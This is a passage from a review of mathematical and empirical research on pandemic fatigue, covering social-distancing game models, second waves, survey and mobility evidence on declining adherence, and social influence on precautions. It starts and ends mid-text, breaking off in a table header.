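Prevalence falls when the actual cost is below the threshold and rises when it is above. Once S is at or below 1/R0, there is no upper limit, because the population has reached herd immunity. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the formula gives these values:

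| Share of population immune | Threshold distancing cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.81 |
| 20% | 2.05 |
| 40% | 2.65 |
| 60% | 6.32 |
| 68% or more | No limit |

With 20% of people immune, a government could lift all restrictions and let the cost return to 2. If people also had 0.2 units of fatigue, the cost would instead jump to 2.2 and prevalence would rise. A government that considered only prevalence and immunity would not foresee this rise.

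The threshold is proportional to prevalence, so a measure that reduces infections also lowers it. In a simulation without fatigue, Carnehl and colleagues introduced a measure that cut the cost by 10% from day 30. Prevalence fell, and by day 50 the threshold had fallen so close to the actual cost that almost any easing would have set off a second wave. When the measure ended on day 90, infections took about three weeks to return to the path they would have followed without it. When the fatigue from the main example was added, the second peak was higher than the first.

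### The lockdown that raised total infections

One simulation includes a strict lockdown modelled on China's, which starts on day 10, lasts a year and cuts social activity by 75%. The second wave after the lockdown reaches 27% of the population. When people tire just as easily but there is no lockdown, the peak is 15%. Without fatigue, the peak is about 0.1%. Total infections are lowest with no lockdown. They increase with the length of the lockdown up to a point, and fall again only if it is very long.

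This result depends on much stronger fatigue. Here k is 0.02 times η and r is 0.01, so the limit k/r is about 5,500 instead of 0.4. After a year of 75% distancing, the cost is about 2,000 times its base level, and almost nobody takes precautions even when a quarter of the population is infected. Even the weakest fatigue in these lockdown runs has a limit of about 1,400.

Carnehl and colleagues chose the fatigue values so that the peak after the lockdown would match China's second wave. The 27% is therefore an input and cannot count as evidence for the mechanism. The model also uses the transmission rate of the early 2020 virus, which the far more transmissible Omicron variant had replaced by the time China lifted its restrictions. The fatigue values therefore had to be high enough to produce the extra spread that Omicron caused.

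The lockdown also comes very close to eliminating the disease. At the model's rates, prevalence after a year would be about one person in a hundred million. The epidemic can regrow from that level in the equations, but most countries have fewer than a hundred million people and would probably have had no cases left. Since the model has no vaccine, more than 68% of people catch the disease whatever the government does. A lockdown can only change where the total falls between that figure and the about 95% expected with no distancing. The moderate run, with fatigue of at most 0.4, supports the weaker claim that a second peak can exceed the first.

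### The case for intervention fatigue

Rypdal and colleagues reached their conclusion about fatigue from case counts, without modelling anyone's payoffs. They treat the reproduction number Rt, the average number of people each case infects at time t, as society's response to the number of new daily infections X:

dRt/dt = −ν(X/X* − 1)

X* is the number of daily infections that society tolerates. Below it, people and governments relax, and Rt rises at a speed set by ν1. Above it, they intervene, and Rt falls at a speed set by ν2·exp(−ν3t), where ν3 is the fatigue rate that weakens the response over time. The model ignores immunity, on the grounds that nearly everybody was still susceptible in November 2020.

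Second waves occur in this model even if the fatigue rate, ν3, is zero, but each wave is weaker than the one before. Turkey's fitted fatigue rate was zero, and in the model its second wave results from relaxation. Fatigue is necessary only when the second wave is stronger than the first, as in much of Europe. The claim in the paper's title is about strong secondary waves, not second waves in general.

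Rypdal and colleagues found in simulations that faster relaxation made the waves die out sooner, which is evidence against the idea that Europe had relaxed too much over the summer. When people relax quickly, cases return to the tolerated level sooner, people respond again, and Rt settles near 1. The researchers acknowledge that increased testing could explain part of the second wave's height, though not its greater length.

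The fitted fatigue rates for Austria and Spain were between 0.2 and 0.3 per eight-day infectious period. At these rates, the response loses half its strength every three or four weeks and has about 1% or less left after six months. Yet several European countries were already bringing infections down again in November 2020, and Rypdal and colleagues note that their model did not capture this. In the model, infections also grow without limit whenever the fatigue rate is above zero.

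This kind of fatigue grows with time, regardless of how much people have distanced, so it keeps growing through a quiet summer. In the main example of Carnehl and colleagues, by contrast, fatigue decays at a rate r of 0.05 per day, so three months of normal life would remove 99% of it. If European populations recovered that fast, fatigue from the spring could not explain the autumn wave.

The fatigue rate ν3 also does not show whether the public stopped complying or the government acted late, since both would give the same estimate. In their preprint's abstract, Rypdal and colleagues attributed Europe's second wave to "general fatigue to interventions", but in the published version they attribute it to a failure to enforce interventions in the autumn.

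In *Impact of pandemic fatigue on the spread of COVID-19*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2021) estimated the effect of fatigue by fitting a model with many linked local populations to confirmed cases in 22 American states and the whole country from March to December 2020. In the model, a share of people become vigilant in response to recent cases, but both the largest share that can become vigilant and people's sensitivity to case numbers decline over time. Removing both declines from the model reduced total cases by 68% on average.

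That figure depends on the assumption that both quantities declined. Tang and colleagues allowed them to fall but never to rise, so anything else that made the later waves larger could be mistaken for fatigue. For example, if tests detected a larger share of infections in autumn than in spring, people's response to each confirmed case would have fallen even if their response to each infection had not. The model also produced more infections when people's memory covered the whole epidemic instead of a limited period, because averaging in the quiet months made a new wave look less alarming.

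### Delay, immunity and conformity

The single-peak proof uses immunity and Rypdal's equations leave it out, but this difference alone does not explain the disagreement. Holding S at 1 in the equations of Carnehl and colleagues removes immunity but does not produce waves. Prevalence near its steady level returns to that level without oscillating, whatever the values of k and r.

The speed of the response matters much more. People in their model adjust instantly to current prevalence, whereas in Rypdal's model Rt takes time to change. Suppose people instead close a fixed fraction of the gap to their best response each day. With a constant cost and S at 1, prevalence then oscillates around its steady level if the average lag is longer than about 20 hours. With a lag of one week, small swings peak every 32 days, and each is about a tenth the size of the one before. Slow learning had the same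 effect in Glaubitz and Fu's model.

A fixed delay can even make successive waves grow. *The Tipping Effect of Delayed Interventions on the Evolution of COVID-19 Incidence* (Rypdal, 2021) replaced the fatigue in the earlier model with a delay between infections and society's response to them. The waves died out when the delay was short and grew when it was longer than about a week. Rypdal puts the lag in recorded cases at one to two weeks, so slow reporting alone could make waves grow. Delay is therefore another explanation for the growing waves that had seemed to require fatigue. If delay is the cause, governments need to act before case numbers rise, rather than make precautions easier to sustain as they would to counter fatigue.

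A second wave can occur without any delay in information if people stop responding to danger altogether. In *Cost and social distancing dynamics in a mathematical model of COVID-19*, the rate at which people in Ontario stop isolating depends only on the accumulated cost of isolation, which never falls. The model produces one large second wave after the peak of May 2020. In the model of Carnehl and colleagues, even unlimited fatigue does not cause a second wave, because fatigued people still distance more when prevalence rises. When the Ontario model is changed so that people do not relax while active cases are high, it produces several later peaks instead of one.

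Over longer periods, immunity does matter. The single-peak proof relies on there being fewer susceptible people at the trough than at the peak, which fails if births or waning immunity replace them. The July 2026 paper *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, by Mohammed and Alsammani, covers this case. Awareness A, an index of perceived risk between 0 and 1, changes according to

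dA/dt = ρI(1 − A) − ωA

where ρ is how strongly people respond to prevalence and ω is the rate at which fatigue erodes awareness. As A rises, people withdraw from contact faster and return more slowly. New susceptible people replace 2% of the population every day, which is far too fast for births but could stand for rapidly waning immunity.

This model produces waves even when nobody is aware of the disease, and they come 76 days apart and die out quickly. With awareness, they come 105 days apart and fade more slowly, and average prevalence is 73% lower. The supply of new susceptible people therefore causes the waves, and behaviour lengthens the time between them.

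Permanent cycles require a behavioural response, but they are rare. Mohammed and Alsammani drew 200,000 random sets of parameters, and only 0.034% of those with an R0 above 1 had an unstable steady state. These cases combine fast withdrawal, slow return, a strong response to prevalence and weak fatigue. Stronger fatigue raises the average level of infection but makes permanent cycles less likely, contrary to what one would expect if fatigue caused the waves. The cycles also depend on delay, since Mohammed and Alsammani proved that the steady state would always be stable if people withdrew and returned instantly.

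These results apply only to diseases whose supply of susceptible people is replenished within months. At human birth rates, awareness would keep its long-run effect only if fatigue took about 130 years to develop. Awareness in this model also fades at the same rate whether or not people have been taking precautions, so the model does not represent fatigue that builds up through effort.

Carnehl and colleagues deliberately did not let the cost of distancing depend on how much other people distance. Mild conformity would not change their conclusion. Suppose social approval adds s times the average level of distancing to the benefit of each extra unit. Everyone's distancing then becomes βηI/(c − s). As long as s is below the base cost c0, the equations keep the same form, with c0 − s in place of c0, so there is still only one peak. But fatigue has more effect: with s = 1, a fatigue of 0.4 raises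 the effective cost by 40%, compared with 20% without conformity.

If conformity is strong enough that s exceeds the cost of distancing, c, however, even a trace of infection leads everybody to isolate completely, because each person's distancing encourages the others. Once fatigue raises the cost above s, distancing can collapse. At a prevalence of 0.001%, distancing halves when the cost rises just 0.012 beyond the point where people begin to relax. Gradual fatigue then has much the same effect as a sudden end to restrictions. Full compliance in the network model of Ye and colleagues breaks down for a similar reason.

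### Players who look ahead

The single-peak theorem assumes myopic players, who treat the cost of infection as fixed. Players with foresight, like those in Reluga's game, would adjust that cost for the risk of catching the disease later anyway. They would also know that distancing now makes it harder to keep distancing later.

Carnehl and colleagues addressed the first point by letting η vary with the expected course of the epidemic. They recalculated the example in which a 10% cut in the cost of distancing ends on day 90, and the results looked much the same, so myopia does not explain why lifting a policy can cause a second wave. The myopic players in the main example are more careful than players with foresight would be, because their η is fixed at the highest value it could take with foresight, which is the value for a life with no further risk of infection.

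The simulation leaves out fatigue, so it does not test the second point. Each player takes the future cost of distancing as given, regardless of their own behaviour. A player who foresaw their own fatigue would have a reason to save effort for the most dangerous weeks. They might then distance less early in the epidemic and more near the peak, but whether this could produce a second peak remains open. Even with a constant cost, Carnehl and colleagues knew of no proof that an epidemic among players with foresight has only one peak. They cite a result by Kruse and Strack that prevalence peaks at most twice when a planner chooses everybody's distancing.

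When people have foresight, there may also be several equilibria, or equilibria in which people behave differently from one another. In *Dynamic Games of Social Distancing during an Epidemic*, Kordonis, Lagos and Papavassilopoulos (2021) studied players who are unsure whether they have been infected. An equilibrium always exists, but players with identical costs and risks may behave very differently. In the model of Carnehl and colleagues, by contrast, everybody distances equally and is equally tired. If some people did most of the distancing, they would also carry most of the fatigue, and average fatigue would be a poor guide to who was about to stop distancing.

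According to *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (Olson and Reluga, 2026), Schnyder and colleagues showed in 2025 that one version of the SIR distancing game, without fatigue, has a single equilibrium. In that equilibrium, distancing depends only on current prevalence and on how many people will still be susceptible when the epidemic ends. With fatigue, distancing would differ between two moments with the same prevalence if people had distanced more before one of them.

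Olson and Reluga consider that version's treatment of costs mathematically convenient but debatable. They proved that the equilibrium is unique for a simpler disease, one that leaves infected people infectious forever. In their game, a vaccine ends the epidemic on a known date, and protection improves in proportion to spending until it is complete. At equilibrium, everybody lives normally at first, then isolates completely until the vaccine arrives.

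Let the time unit be how long an early case takes to infect one other person, and suppose that one unit of complete isolation is as bad as a sixth of an infection. If 2% of people are infected at the start and the vaccine is six units away, isolation begins after 3.1 units, when 32% are infected. Waiting this long is also best for the population as a whole, so nobody gains by free-riding. Rising fatigue would make a long isolation harder to bear and would presumably delay its start. Fatigue could not cause a second wave here, because nobody recovers from the disease and so prevalence never falls.

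*Dynamic Population Games* (2021) presents a more general approach that could accommodate fatigue but has so far been used for other purposes. Each player has a state that changes over time and both affects and responds to the player's actions. Players can value future payoffs as well as present ones. Elokda, Bolognani and Hota applied this approach to epidemics in *A Dynamic Population Model of Strategic Interaction and Migration under Epidemic Risk* (2021), where players choose how much to interact and whether to move to a safer zone. In this model, a player's state consists of infection status and location, with no record of past effort or past outbreaks.

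Related games also leave out fatigue and memory. In *Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics* (2022), players are myopic and weigh a constant cost of protection against the current risk. Maitra and colleagues cite an SIS game by Maitra, Hota and Srivastava with non-myopic players, whose decisions again depend on infection status.

Adding fatigue to this framework would be straightforward in principle. *Dynamic Population Games* suggests an animal's hunger as a possible state, and tiredness would work similarly, rising with effort and falling with rest. The proof that an equilibrium exists requires a finite number of states, so a model could use a few levels of tiredness instead of the continuous integral. But that proof concerns stationary equilibria, in which behaviour and the distribution of states no longer change. In the epidemic game of Elokda, Bolognani and Hota,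 the disease has died out by the time play reaches such an equilibrium. To find out whether tired players with foresight cause a second wave, a modeller would have to solve for their behaviour during the epidemic.

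## Evidence on whether adherence declined through fatigue

People distanced less as the first year of COVID-19 went on, in both rich and poor countries. Whether fatigue was the cause is much less clear, because the rules, people's view of the danger and the behaviour of others were also changing.

### Less distancing, more masks

Imperial College London and the polling firm YouGov collected 238,797 survey responses in 14 countries between April and November 2020. People rated their precautions on a five-point scale. The table compares later months with the first 30 days after each country's first compulsory measure, allowing for changes in how strict the rules were:

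| Behaviour | Change after 5–6 months | Change after 7–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Phone data from 124 countries show a similar decline in distancing. At first, people spent much more time at home than they had in early 2020. Five to six months later, that increase had shrunk by 44%, or by 35% after allowing for national death trends, internet searches for COVID and temperature.

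Fatigue would have to be strong to explain a decline of that size. In the model of Carnehl and colleagues, distancing at a given prevalence is inversely proportional to its cost, so a 35% drop would require the cost to rise by about 54%. In their main example, fatigue can raise the cost by at most 20%, which would reduce distancing by 17%.

Mask use rose while distancing declined. This seems to favour fatigue as an explanation, because wearing a mask takes little effort and people get used to it, whereas people who had stopped worrying about the virus should have given up masks as well. But masks were scarce in the spring of 2020, which partly explains the rise. Masks may also have replaced some distancing. If they halve transmission, the prevalence at which distancing becomes worthwhile doubles, so people could reasonably go out more without being tired of staying in.

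Changes in the rules can make a decline in adherence look larger than it was. ContagionLive's *Drop in Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Reflects Pandemic Fatigue* describes an American survey in which the share of people who stayed at home except for essential activities or exercise fell from 79.6% to 41.1% during 2020, while the share who wore face coverings rose from 39.2% to 88.6%. Many states lifted their stay-at-home orders in that time, so some of the people who started going out were still following the rules.

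Distancing partly recovered in the autumn. In the surveys, the recovery reversed 18% of the earlier decline, but only 5% after adjusting for deaths, searches and temperature. Most of the recovery therefore looks like a response to renewed danger, and tired people in the model of Carnehl and colleagues would also respond this way.

Financial hardship alone does not seem to explain the decline in adherence. Over the first five to six months, visits to shops and leisure venues rose by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries but by only 14.7 points in low-income ones, where lost earnings are presumably harder to bear. However, people in low-income countries had initially cut their visits by 16 points less, so they had less effort to tire of and fewer visits to resume.

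### Stricter and longer restrictions

If effort causes fatigue, adherence should fall faster under stricter rules. Italy provides a test, because from November 2020 the government placed each region in a yellow, orange or red tier according to the local epidemic. Yellow brought a night curfew, orange added a ban on travel between municipalities, and red told people to stay at home. Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022), in *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, followed movement among Facebook users and time at home among Google users until the end of May 2021. They estimated a general trend for the whole period and a further trend that restarted whenever a region changed tier. Together, the two trends give these daily changes, in percentage points relative to normal life:

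| | Yellow | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in movement | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Fall in time at home | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Delussu and colleagues conclude that adherence fell twice as fast in the red tier as in the yellow one, but the ratio is more than three in their movement data and one and a half in their data on time at home. Strict rules still kept much of their effect. Movement was about 20 points lower at the start of a red period than at the start of a yellow one, and at these rates the difference would take four months to disappear.

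The evidence for a general decline is stronger than the evidence for a faster decline under strict rules. Adding separate trends for each tier raised the share of variation that the model explained only from 45.3% to 45.4% for movement, and from 70.5% to 70.7% for time at home. The analysis treats each region's days as independent observations, but people who stay in one day tend to stay in the next. It therefore probably overstates how precise the estimates are.

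The results hardly changed when Delussu and colleagues accounted for local cases, hospital admissions or intensive care admissions. However, their model does not account for the weather, and the study ran from November to May. About 30% of Italians had also received a vaccine by mid-May. Warmer days and vaccines would both have encouraged people to go out, and the general trend includes their effects.

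*Mobility and Economic Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions in Italy*, a 2021 analysis of mobile-network data, also found that movement dropped when a region entered a stricter tier, then rose by about 7% a week while the rules stayed the same.

In *Lockdown Fatigue*, Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021) studied 152 countries up to the end of 2020. They used a 0-to-100 index of government restrictions and counted the days each country had spent at 70 or above. On average, tightening restrictions by one standard deviation was followed by up to 75% fewer deaths than otherwise projected. After 120 days at 70 or above, the effect on deaths was significantly weaker.

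If people had stopped complying, it should have shown first in their movements. After 120 days of strict rules, tighter rules reduced workplace visits by less than before, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in the effect on the reproduction number. A given drop in workplace visits prevented fewer deaths than before, which Goldstein and colleagues take as a sign that people were tiring of other precautions, such as wearing masks and keeping their distance. The survey data make that doubtful, at least for masks.

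They also suggest that better testing and treatment may have weakened the link between lockdowns and deaths. Later lockdowns may also have had less behaviour left to change. A lockdown in March 2020 interrupted normal life, but by November many people had already been working from home and avoiding crowds for months. In that case, new restrictions would save fewer lives even if everybody obeyed them.

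### The dispute over behavioural fatigue

The argument about fatigue began before most Europeans were under restrictions. On 9 March 2020 Chris Whitty, the UK's Chief Medical Officer, warned that if restrictions came too early, "people will understandably get fatigued". Within a week, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. The UK locked down on 23 March, and the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson later estimated that locking down a week earlier would have saved 20,000 lives.

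In *Behavioral Fatigue* (2020), Harvey, who had signed the letter, looked for the evidence himself. The most relevant study he found used 13 surveys in Hong Kong during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Hygiene measures stayed fairly steady while distancing declined, much as happened with COVID-19. But worry about infection declined over the same months, which could explain the fall in distancing. In Canada, some people quarantined during the 2003 SARS outbreak stayed in quarantine past their release date or kept avoiding crowds afterwards, the opposite of what fatigue would predict.

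Harvey also considered "evacuation fatigue", in which people stop obeying orders to flee hurricanes or wildfires after several false alarms. They may be exhausted, but they may also have concluded that the next alarm will probably be false. He adds that the comparison is poor because evacuating does not stop a hurricane, whereas staying at home slows an epidemic.

Harvey holds that behavioural fatigue must resemble muscle fatigue. It should build up through continuous effort, feel exhausting and go away after a break, and harder or longer effort should require a longer break. He excludes other reasons for giving up, such as growing irritation with the rules or missing one's friends more over time. Apart from the feeling of exhaustion, the fatigue equation of Carnehl and colleagues matches his definition closely, but it also covers some of what he excludes. For example, missing one's friends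 makes distancing harder the longer it lasts, and a visit makes it easier again. A modeller would count that as fatigue whether or not anybody felt exhausted.

His conclusion that fatigue "is not a real phenomenon" also goes further than his evidence. He finds only that there is too little research to settle whether fatigue affects compliance, which is a good reason not to delay a lockdown because of fatigue.

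By October 2020, there were data from the pandemic itself. In *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, Michie, West and Harvey (2020) wrote that the UK had not yet seen a decline in compliance that could count as fatigue. They did think that too few people were following the rules, and proposed asking whether people had the capability, opportunity and motivation to do so. For example, a worker without sick pay may be unable to isolate even on the first day. This lowers compliance from the start instead of making it fall over time. The remedy is money, whereas a tired person might need a rest from restrictions. Michie and colleagues also complained that the same idea had at least five names, including "emergency fatigue" and "adherence fatigue".

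In January 2021, as England and Scotland entered another lockdown, Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued in the BMJ article *Pandemic fatigue?* that public debate misrepresented how well people were following the rules.

Support for the rules is also separate from adherence to them. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* argues that governments need to do more than win support for a measure if they want people to follow it. Support does seem to depend on time. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* reports a German experiment in which a lockdown's duration reduced acceptance more than anything else did, while its extent and flexibility made little difference. However, participants were judging how long a lockdown would last, so they could object to a long one before experiencing it. In the closure model of Pedro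 and colleagues, support instead depends on losses that have already built up.

### Asking people how tired they are

Researchers who thought fatigue was real tried to measure it directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. In *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023) asked people in Denmark and Germany how far they agreed with six statements. Three were about being tired of hearing about COVID-19, and the other three, such as "I am losing my spirit to fight against COVID-19", were about being tired of the precautions.

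Among the 34,582 participants, average fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021 and had fallen again by September. People who reported more fatigue also reported less distancing, but the relationship was modest. In an analysis that controlled only for time, fatigue explained about 4% of the remaining variation in distancing in Denmark and 10% in Germany. It explained less when the analysis also included trust, worry and perceived risk.

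That relationship is weaker support for the fatigue models than it seems. In those models, effort causes fatigue, so among people who face the same risk, the most careful should also be the most tired. The surveys found that tired people were less careful. This could happen if fatigue had already made them relax, but also if people who never liked the precautions tended to call themselves tired of them. Low trust in institutions was one of the strongest predictors of fatigue in both countries, which is consistent with the second explanation.

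Following the same people over time partly solves this problem, because a person's general dislike of precautions stays roughly constant. In the Danish panel, people who became more tired than usual paid slightly less attention to hygiene and to news about the pandemic. For distancing and masks, Lilleholt and colleagues report a link with fatigue only when comparing different people, not when following the same person over time. This fits poorly with the fatigue explanation, which is mostly about distancing. However, the panel may have understated the effect. It began months into the pandemic, when many people were probably already tired. A month of careful distancing could also have raised fatigue while fatigue was reducing distancing, so the two effects could have partly cancelled out in the data.

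The team also ran an experiment with 1,584 Americans. One group wrote about things that had recently demotivated them from taking precautions, and another about things that had motivated them. The first group then reported more fatigue and weaker intentions to take precautions, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is evidence that motivation affects intentions, but the team acknowledge that they did not manipulate exhaustion, and a few minutes of writing cannot reproduce months of effort.

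Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues surveyed 49,116 people in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021 (*Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). They defined fatigue as feeling unable to keep up with restrictions. Fatigue increased with time and with the severity of restrictions, as the models would predict, and decreased when more people were dying. It also led to political discontent, including support for protests and conspiratorial thinking. Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States* singles out loneliness as a cause of both fatigue and mistrust.

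The findings of Jørgensen and colleagues are the best evidence against the claim that fatigue is a myth, because people in several countries reported it and it varied with circumstances in a sensible way. But the study linked fatigue to discontent, which is a different outcome from compliance. The finding on deaths is also a problem for modellers, because deaths make staying at home seem more worthwhile without making it less tiring. When people say they can't keep up, they may be weighing the burden of distancing against the danger, whereas modellers need a measure of the burden alone.

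*Pandemic Fatigue and Preferences for COVID-19 Public Health and Social Measures* also found that fatigue was associated with how people weighed risks and costs. In this survey experiment in China, 689 people chose between packages of public health measures with different consequences. Those with higher fatigue scores gave less weight to the risk of infection and more to lost income.

### Three causes that look alike

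The difficulty is easy to see in a two-action game with logit choice. Let B be the perceived benefit of distancing, c its cost, x the share of other people who distance and δ the strength of social influence. The advantage of distancing is

ΔE = B − c + δ(2x − 1)

Suppose the perceived benefit B is 1, the cost c is 0.9, δ is 0.2 and 75% of other people distance. Then ΔE is 0.2, and with a sensitivity λ of 5, a person distances with a probability of 73%. This probability would fall to 50% if the cost rose to 1.1 because people were tired, if the perceived benefit fell to 0.8 because the virus seemed less dangerous, or if the share of others who distance fell to 25%. Researchers cannot tell from compliance data alone which of these changes occurred, however many people or countries the data cover.

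Most of the studies use case numbers and deaths to control for risk, but these only partly capture the risk people perceive. Perceived risk can fall while deaths stay the same, for instance because people have learned that outdoor meetings are safer or have recovered from a mild infection. Any such fall becomes part of the time trend and looks like fatigue.

Social influence is even harder to separate from fatigue, because people who are not tired may copy those who are. An analysis that adjusts for what others do would then remove part of fatigue's effect, while one that does not adjust would attribute all of the copying to fatigue. In the phone data, distancing declined less in countries where people tend to trust strangers, even after allowing for income, inequality and trust in institutions, which suggests that other people influence adherence.

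The three causes do make different predictions about individuals:

| Cause | Who should relax most | Effect of a break from distancing, at the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Those who have distanced most | They distance more again |
| Lower perceived risk | Those whose estimate of the danger has fallen most | None |
| Influence of others | Those whose contacts have relaxed | None, unless their contacts change too |

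To test these predictions, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, using phone data to measure how much they distance and regularly asking them about perceived risk and their friends' behaviour. If fatigue matters, past effort should predict relaxation even among people who perceive the same risk and have equally careful friends. But the people who distance most also have the most room to relax, so this pattern could appear without fatigue.

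Harvey argued that people recover from fatigue during a break from a rule, so if they comply less when the rule returns than they would have if it had stayed in force, that would be clear evidence against fatigue. The evidence would be less clear than he suggests, because the break may have been too short for people to recover or may have convinced them that the danger was over. Comparing regions with the same prevalence but different histories of restrictions would be a better test, though memory can still confound it. Italian regions that spent longer in the red tier had usually had worse outbreaks, and people who remember a bad outbreak may be more careful.

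### How fast fatigue builds up and fades

None of these studies estimates both of the rates that the model of Carnehl and colleagues needs. Delussu and colleagues measured how fast adherence fell, but their method assumes a pattern of recovery. The trend for each tier restarts from zero whenever a region changes tier, as if people recovered immediately, while the general trend allows no recovery. Goldstein and colleagues add up strict days whether or not they were consecutive, so in December a day of lockdown from April counts as much as one from the week before. The models that Rypdal and Tang fitted to case counts let people's response weaken over time but never recover.

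Lilleholt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people recover from fatigue between waves or carry it from one wave to the next. Reported fatigue fell after March 2021, which suggests some recovery, but the epidemic was also slowing down, and their surveys did not record how much of a rest from precautions each person had had.

The timing of the decline in distancing allows a rough guess at the half-life of fatigue. If people keep up a steady effort, fatigue reaches 95% of its limit in a little over four half-lives. That takes two months in the main example of Carnehl and colleagues, where fatigue halves in two weeks. The decline in the international data took five to six months to level off, which would correspond to a half-life of five or six weeks if fatigue caused the whole decline. The other explanations make that unlikely.

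Even at this slower rate, about 95% of the fatigue from France's first lockdown would have disappeared in the more than five months before the second. Yet Delussu and colleagues cite a French study by Di Domenico and colleagues in which adherence fell faster during the second lockdown than during the first. Either people recover much more slowly than this rate implies, or something other than leftover fatigue made the second lockdown harder to sustain. The rules were looser the second time, with schools open, so the two declines are not strictly comparable.

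## Evidence on social influence and tests of fitted models

Compliance data alone cannot separate fatigue from copying, but researchers have also studied social influence separately. People tend to take precautions when those close to them do, but it is less clear how much of this is due to influence, or whether statistics about strangers' behaviour also influence people.

### Friends, fellow citizens and peers

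In *Social influence matters*, Tunçgenç, El Zein and colleagues (2021) surveyed 6,675 people in 115 countries in the spring of 2020. Respondents rated how closely they, their close circle, their country and the rest of the world followed the local advice on distancing. The close circle was the people they had talked to in the past week and would turn to for comfort or advice, typically four people.

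The best predictor of a person's adherence was how well they thought their close circle was adhering. A one-standard-deviation difference in the circle's perceived adherence was associated with a difference of 0.38 standard deviations in the respondent's own, after controlling for demographics and the strictness of local rules. The figure was 0.31 for the respondent's approval of the rules and 0.04 for the perceived adherence of people around the world. Fellow citizens' perceived adherence predicted the respondent's own only among those who felt completely at one with their country, and only weakly among them. This pattern fits the network model of Ye and colleagues, where people conform to their neighbours, better than models where they conform to the whole population.

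Friends can behave alike without influencing each other, because they often live under similar conditions and may have become friends because they were similar. People may also assume that their friends behave as they do. Tunçgenç and colleagues acknowledge that a single round of self-reports cannot establish cause and effect, but they think influence is the more likely explanation because their results match other studies of norms. Many of those studies are also observational, a criticism that *Descriptive, injunctive, or the synergy of both?* makes of research on why Japanese people followed official requests that carried no penalty.

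Friends' approval had a coefficient of only 0.05 and seemed to matter much less than their behaviour. The comparison is not quite fair, because respondents rated their own and their friends' adherence on the same scale but rated approval on a different one. Anyone who took a strict view of "following the advice exactly" would rate themselves and their friends low, which strengthens the link between the two ratings. Friends' approval may also change a person's own view of what is right, and the analysis would then count this effect under the person's own approval. The respondents were mostly educated young women, and their reported adherence correlated only weakly (−0.21) with how much they said they had been going out.

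Antisocial influence may affect behaviour more than prosocial influence does. *Mental health and socio-cognitive predictors of adherence to COVID-19 social distancing rules* describes a test in which adolescents in England rated how they would behave, saw a computer-generated number presented as the average for their age group, and rated themselves again. Those who shifted more towards antisocial answers had distanced less during the pandemic, but how much they shifted towards prosocial answers had little relation to distancing. One possible reason is that friends invited them to parties more often than they encouraged them to stay at home. The usual social term, δ(2x − 1), gives both kinds of influence equal strength.

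### Approval and observation in an experiment

An experiment can rule out the possibility that people merely resemble their friends. In *The transmission game* (Woike, Hafenbrädl and colleagues, 2022), people chose in each of 25 rounds between a safe action worth 8 points and a risky one worth 40. Eight of the 100 players in a group started out infected, though the instructions described infection only as turning from blue to purple. A healthy player who met an infected one caught the infection with a probability of 5% if both had played safe, 15% if one had taken the risk and 25% if both had. Players who ended the game infected lost all their points, which were otherwise worth money. Players did not know whether they or anyone else was infected. The risky action always had the higher expected payoff for the individual, but once more than 10% of choices were risky, additional risk-taking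 lowered the group's average payoff.

In May 2020, 600 Americans played under six conditions, with 100 people in each:

| What players saw | Risky choices | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 41.8% | 69.1% |
| A message urging the safe action | 18.6% | 43.3% |
| A demonstration of how one early infection spreads | 30.0% | 56.5% |
| A simulator to try out before the game | 33.6% | 60.4% |
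| The number of infections in an earlier group | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| How many people in the earlier group played safe | 45.8% | 72.8% |

Charalambous cites this experiment as evidence that only injunctive messages consistently reduce risk-taking, and that descriptive ones can backfire. This claim is too strong, because Woike and colleagues tested only one message of each kind, and the two explanations of how infection spreads also reduced risk-taking. The evidence of a backfire is a difference of four percentage points, which could easily arise by chance between groups of 100 in which some people always took the risk and others never did.

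The successful message was "Choose action G to protect your and other players' bonus money", where G was the safe action. It followed an explanation of the harm that the risky action could do. The message combines a moral appeal with an instruction and a reminder of self-interest, and it does not mention what other players approve of. Its large effect therefore only loosely supports the approval terms in the models.

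The descriptive information matches those models more closely. People in the earlier group had played safe about 64% of the time, so on average players learned that a majority was careful. A term such as δ(2x − 1) would then favour the safe action, but players took no fewer risks. The people they learned about were strangers who had already finished playing, which fits the survey finding that distant people's behaviour matters little. Information about strangers may still have an effect in other settings, as Charalambous also cites a large study in which accurate information about others' vaccination made people more willing to accept a COVID-19 vaccine.

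*A new experimental approach to manipulate social identity and social norms* describes a design that comes closer to testing the influence of friends. Players in a virtual world belong to a group, and the researchers vary whether most group members wear goggles and take baths to protect themselves from a contagious disease.

The game is also relevant to the assumption that people respond to current prevalence. Players who watched infections rise in the earlier group were the most likely to start with risky choices and then switch permanently to safe ones. They reacted to the rise but did not anticipate it, much like the myopic players in most of the models.

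### Free-riding in choices between vaccines

Vaccination games predict that high coverage makes people less willing to vaccinate. Verelst, Kessels and colleagues tested this in *No Such Thing as a Free-Rider?* (2021) with 4,802 people in the UK, France and Belgium. Each respondent chose ten times between two imaginary vaccines, either for themselves or for their youngest child. The vaccines differed in effectiveness, mild side effects, ease of access, the disease they prevented, and coverage, both among friends and family and in the whole population.

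Higher coverage made a vaccine more attractive in every country, for adults and for children. The table converts the average estimates into the chance of choosing the better-scoring of two vaccines that are otherwise identical:

| Respondents | Population coverage 90% instead of 30% | Friends' and family's coverage 90% instead of 30% | Effectiveness 90% instead of 50% |
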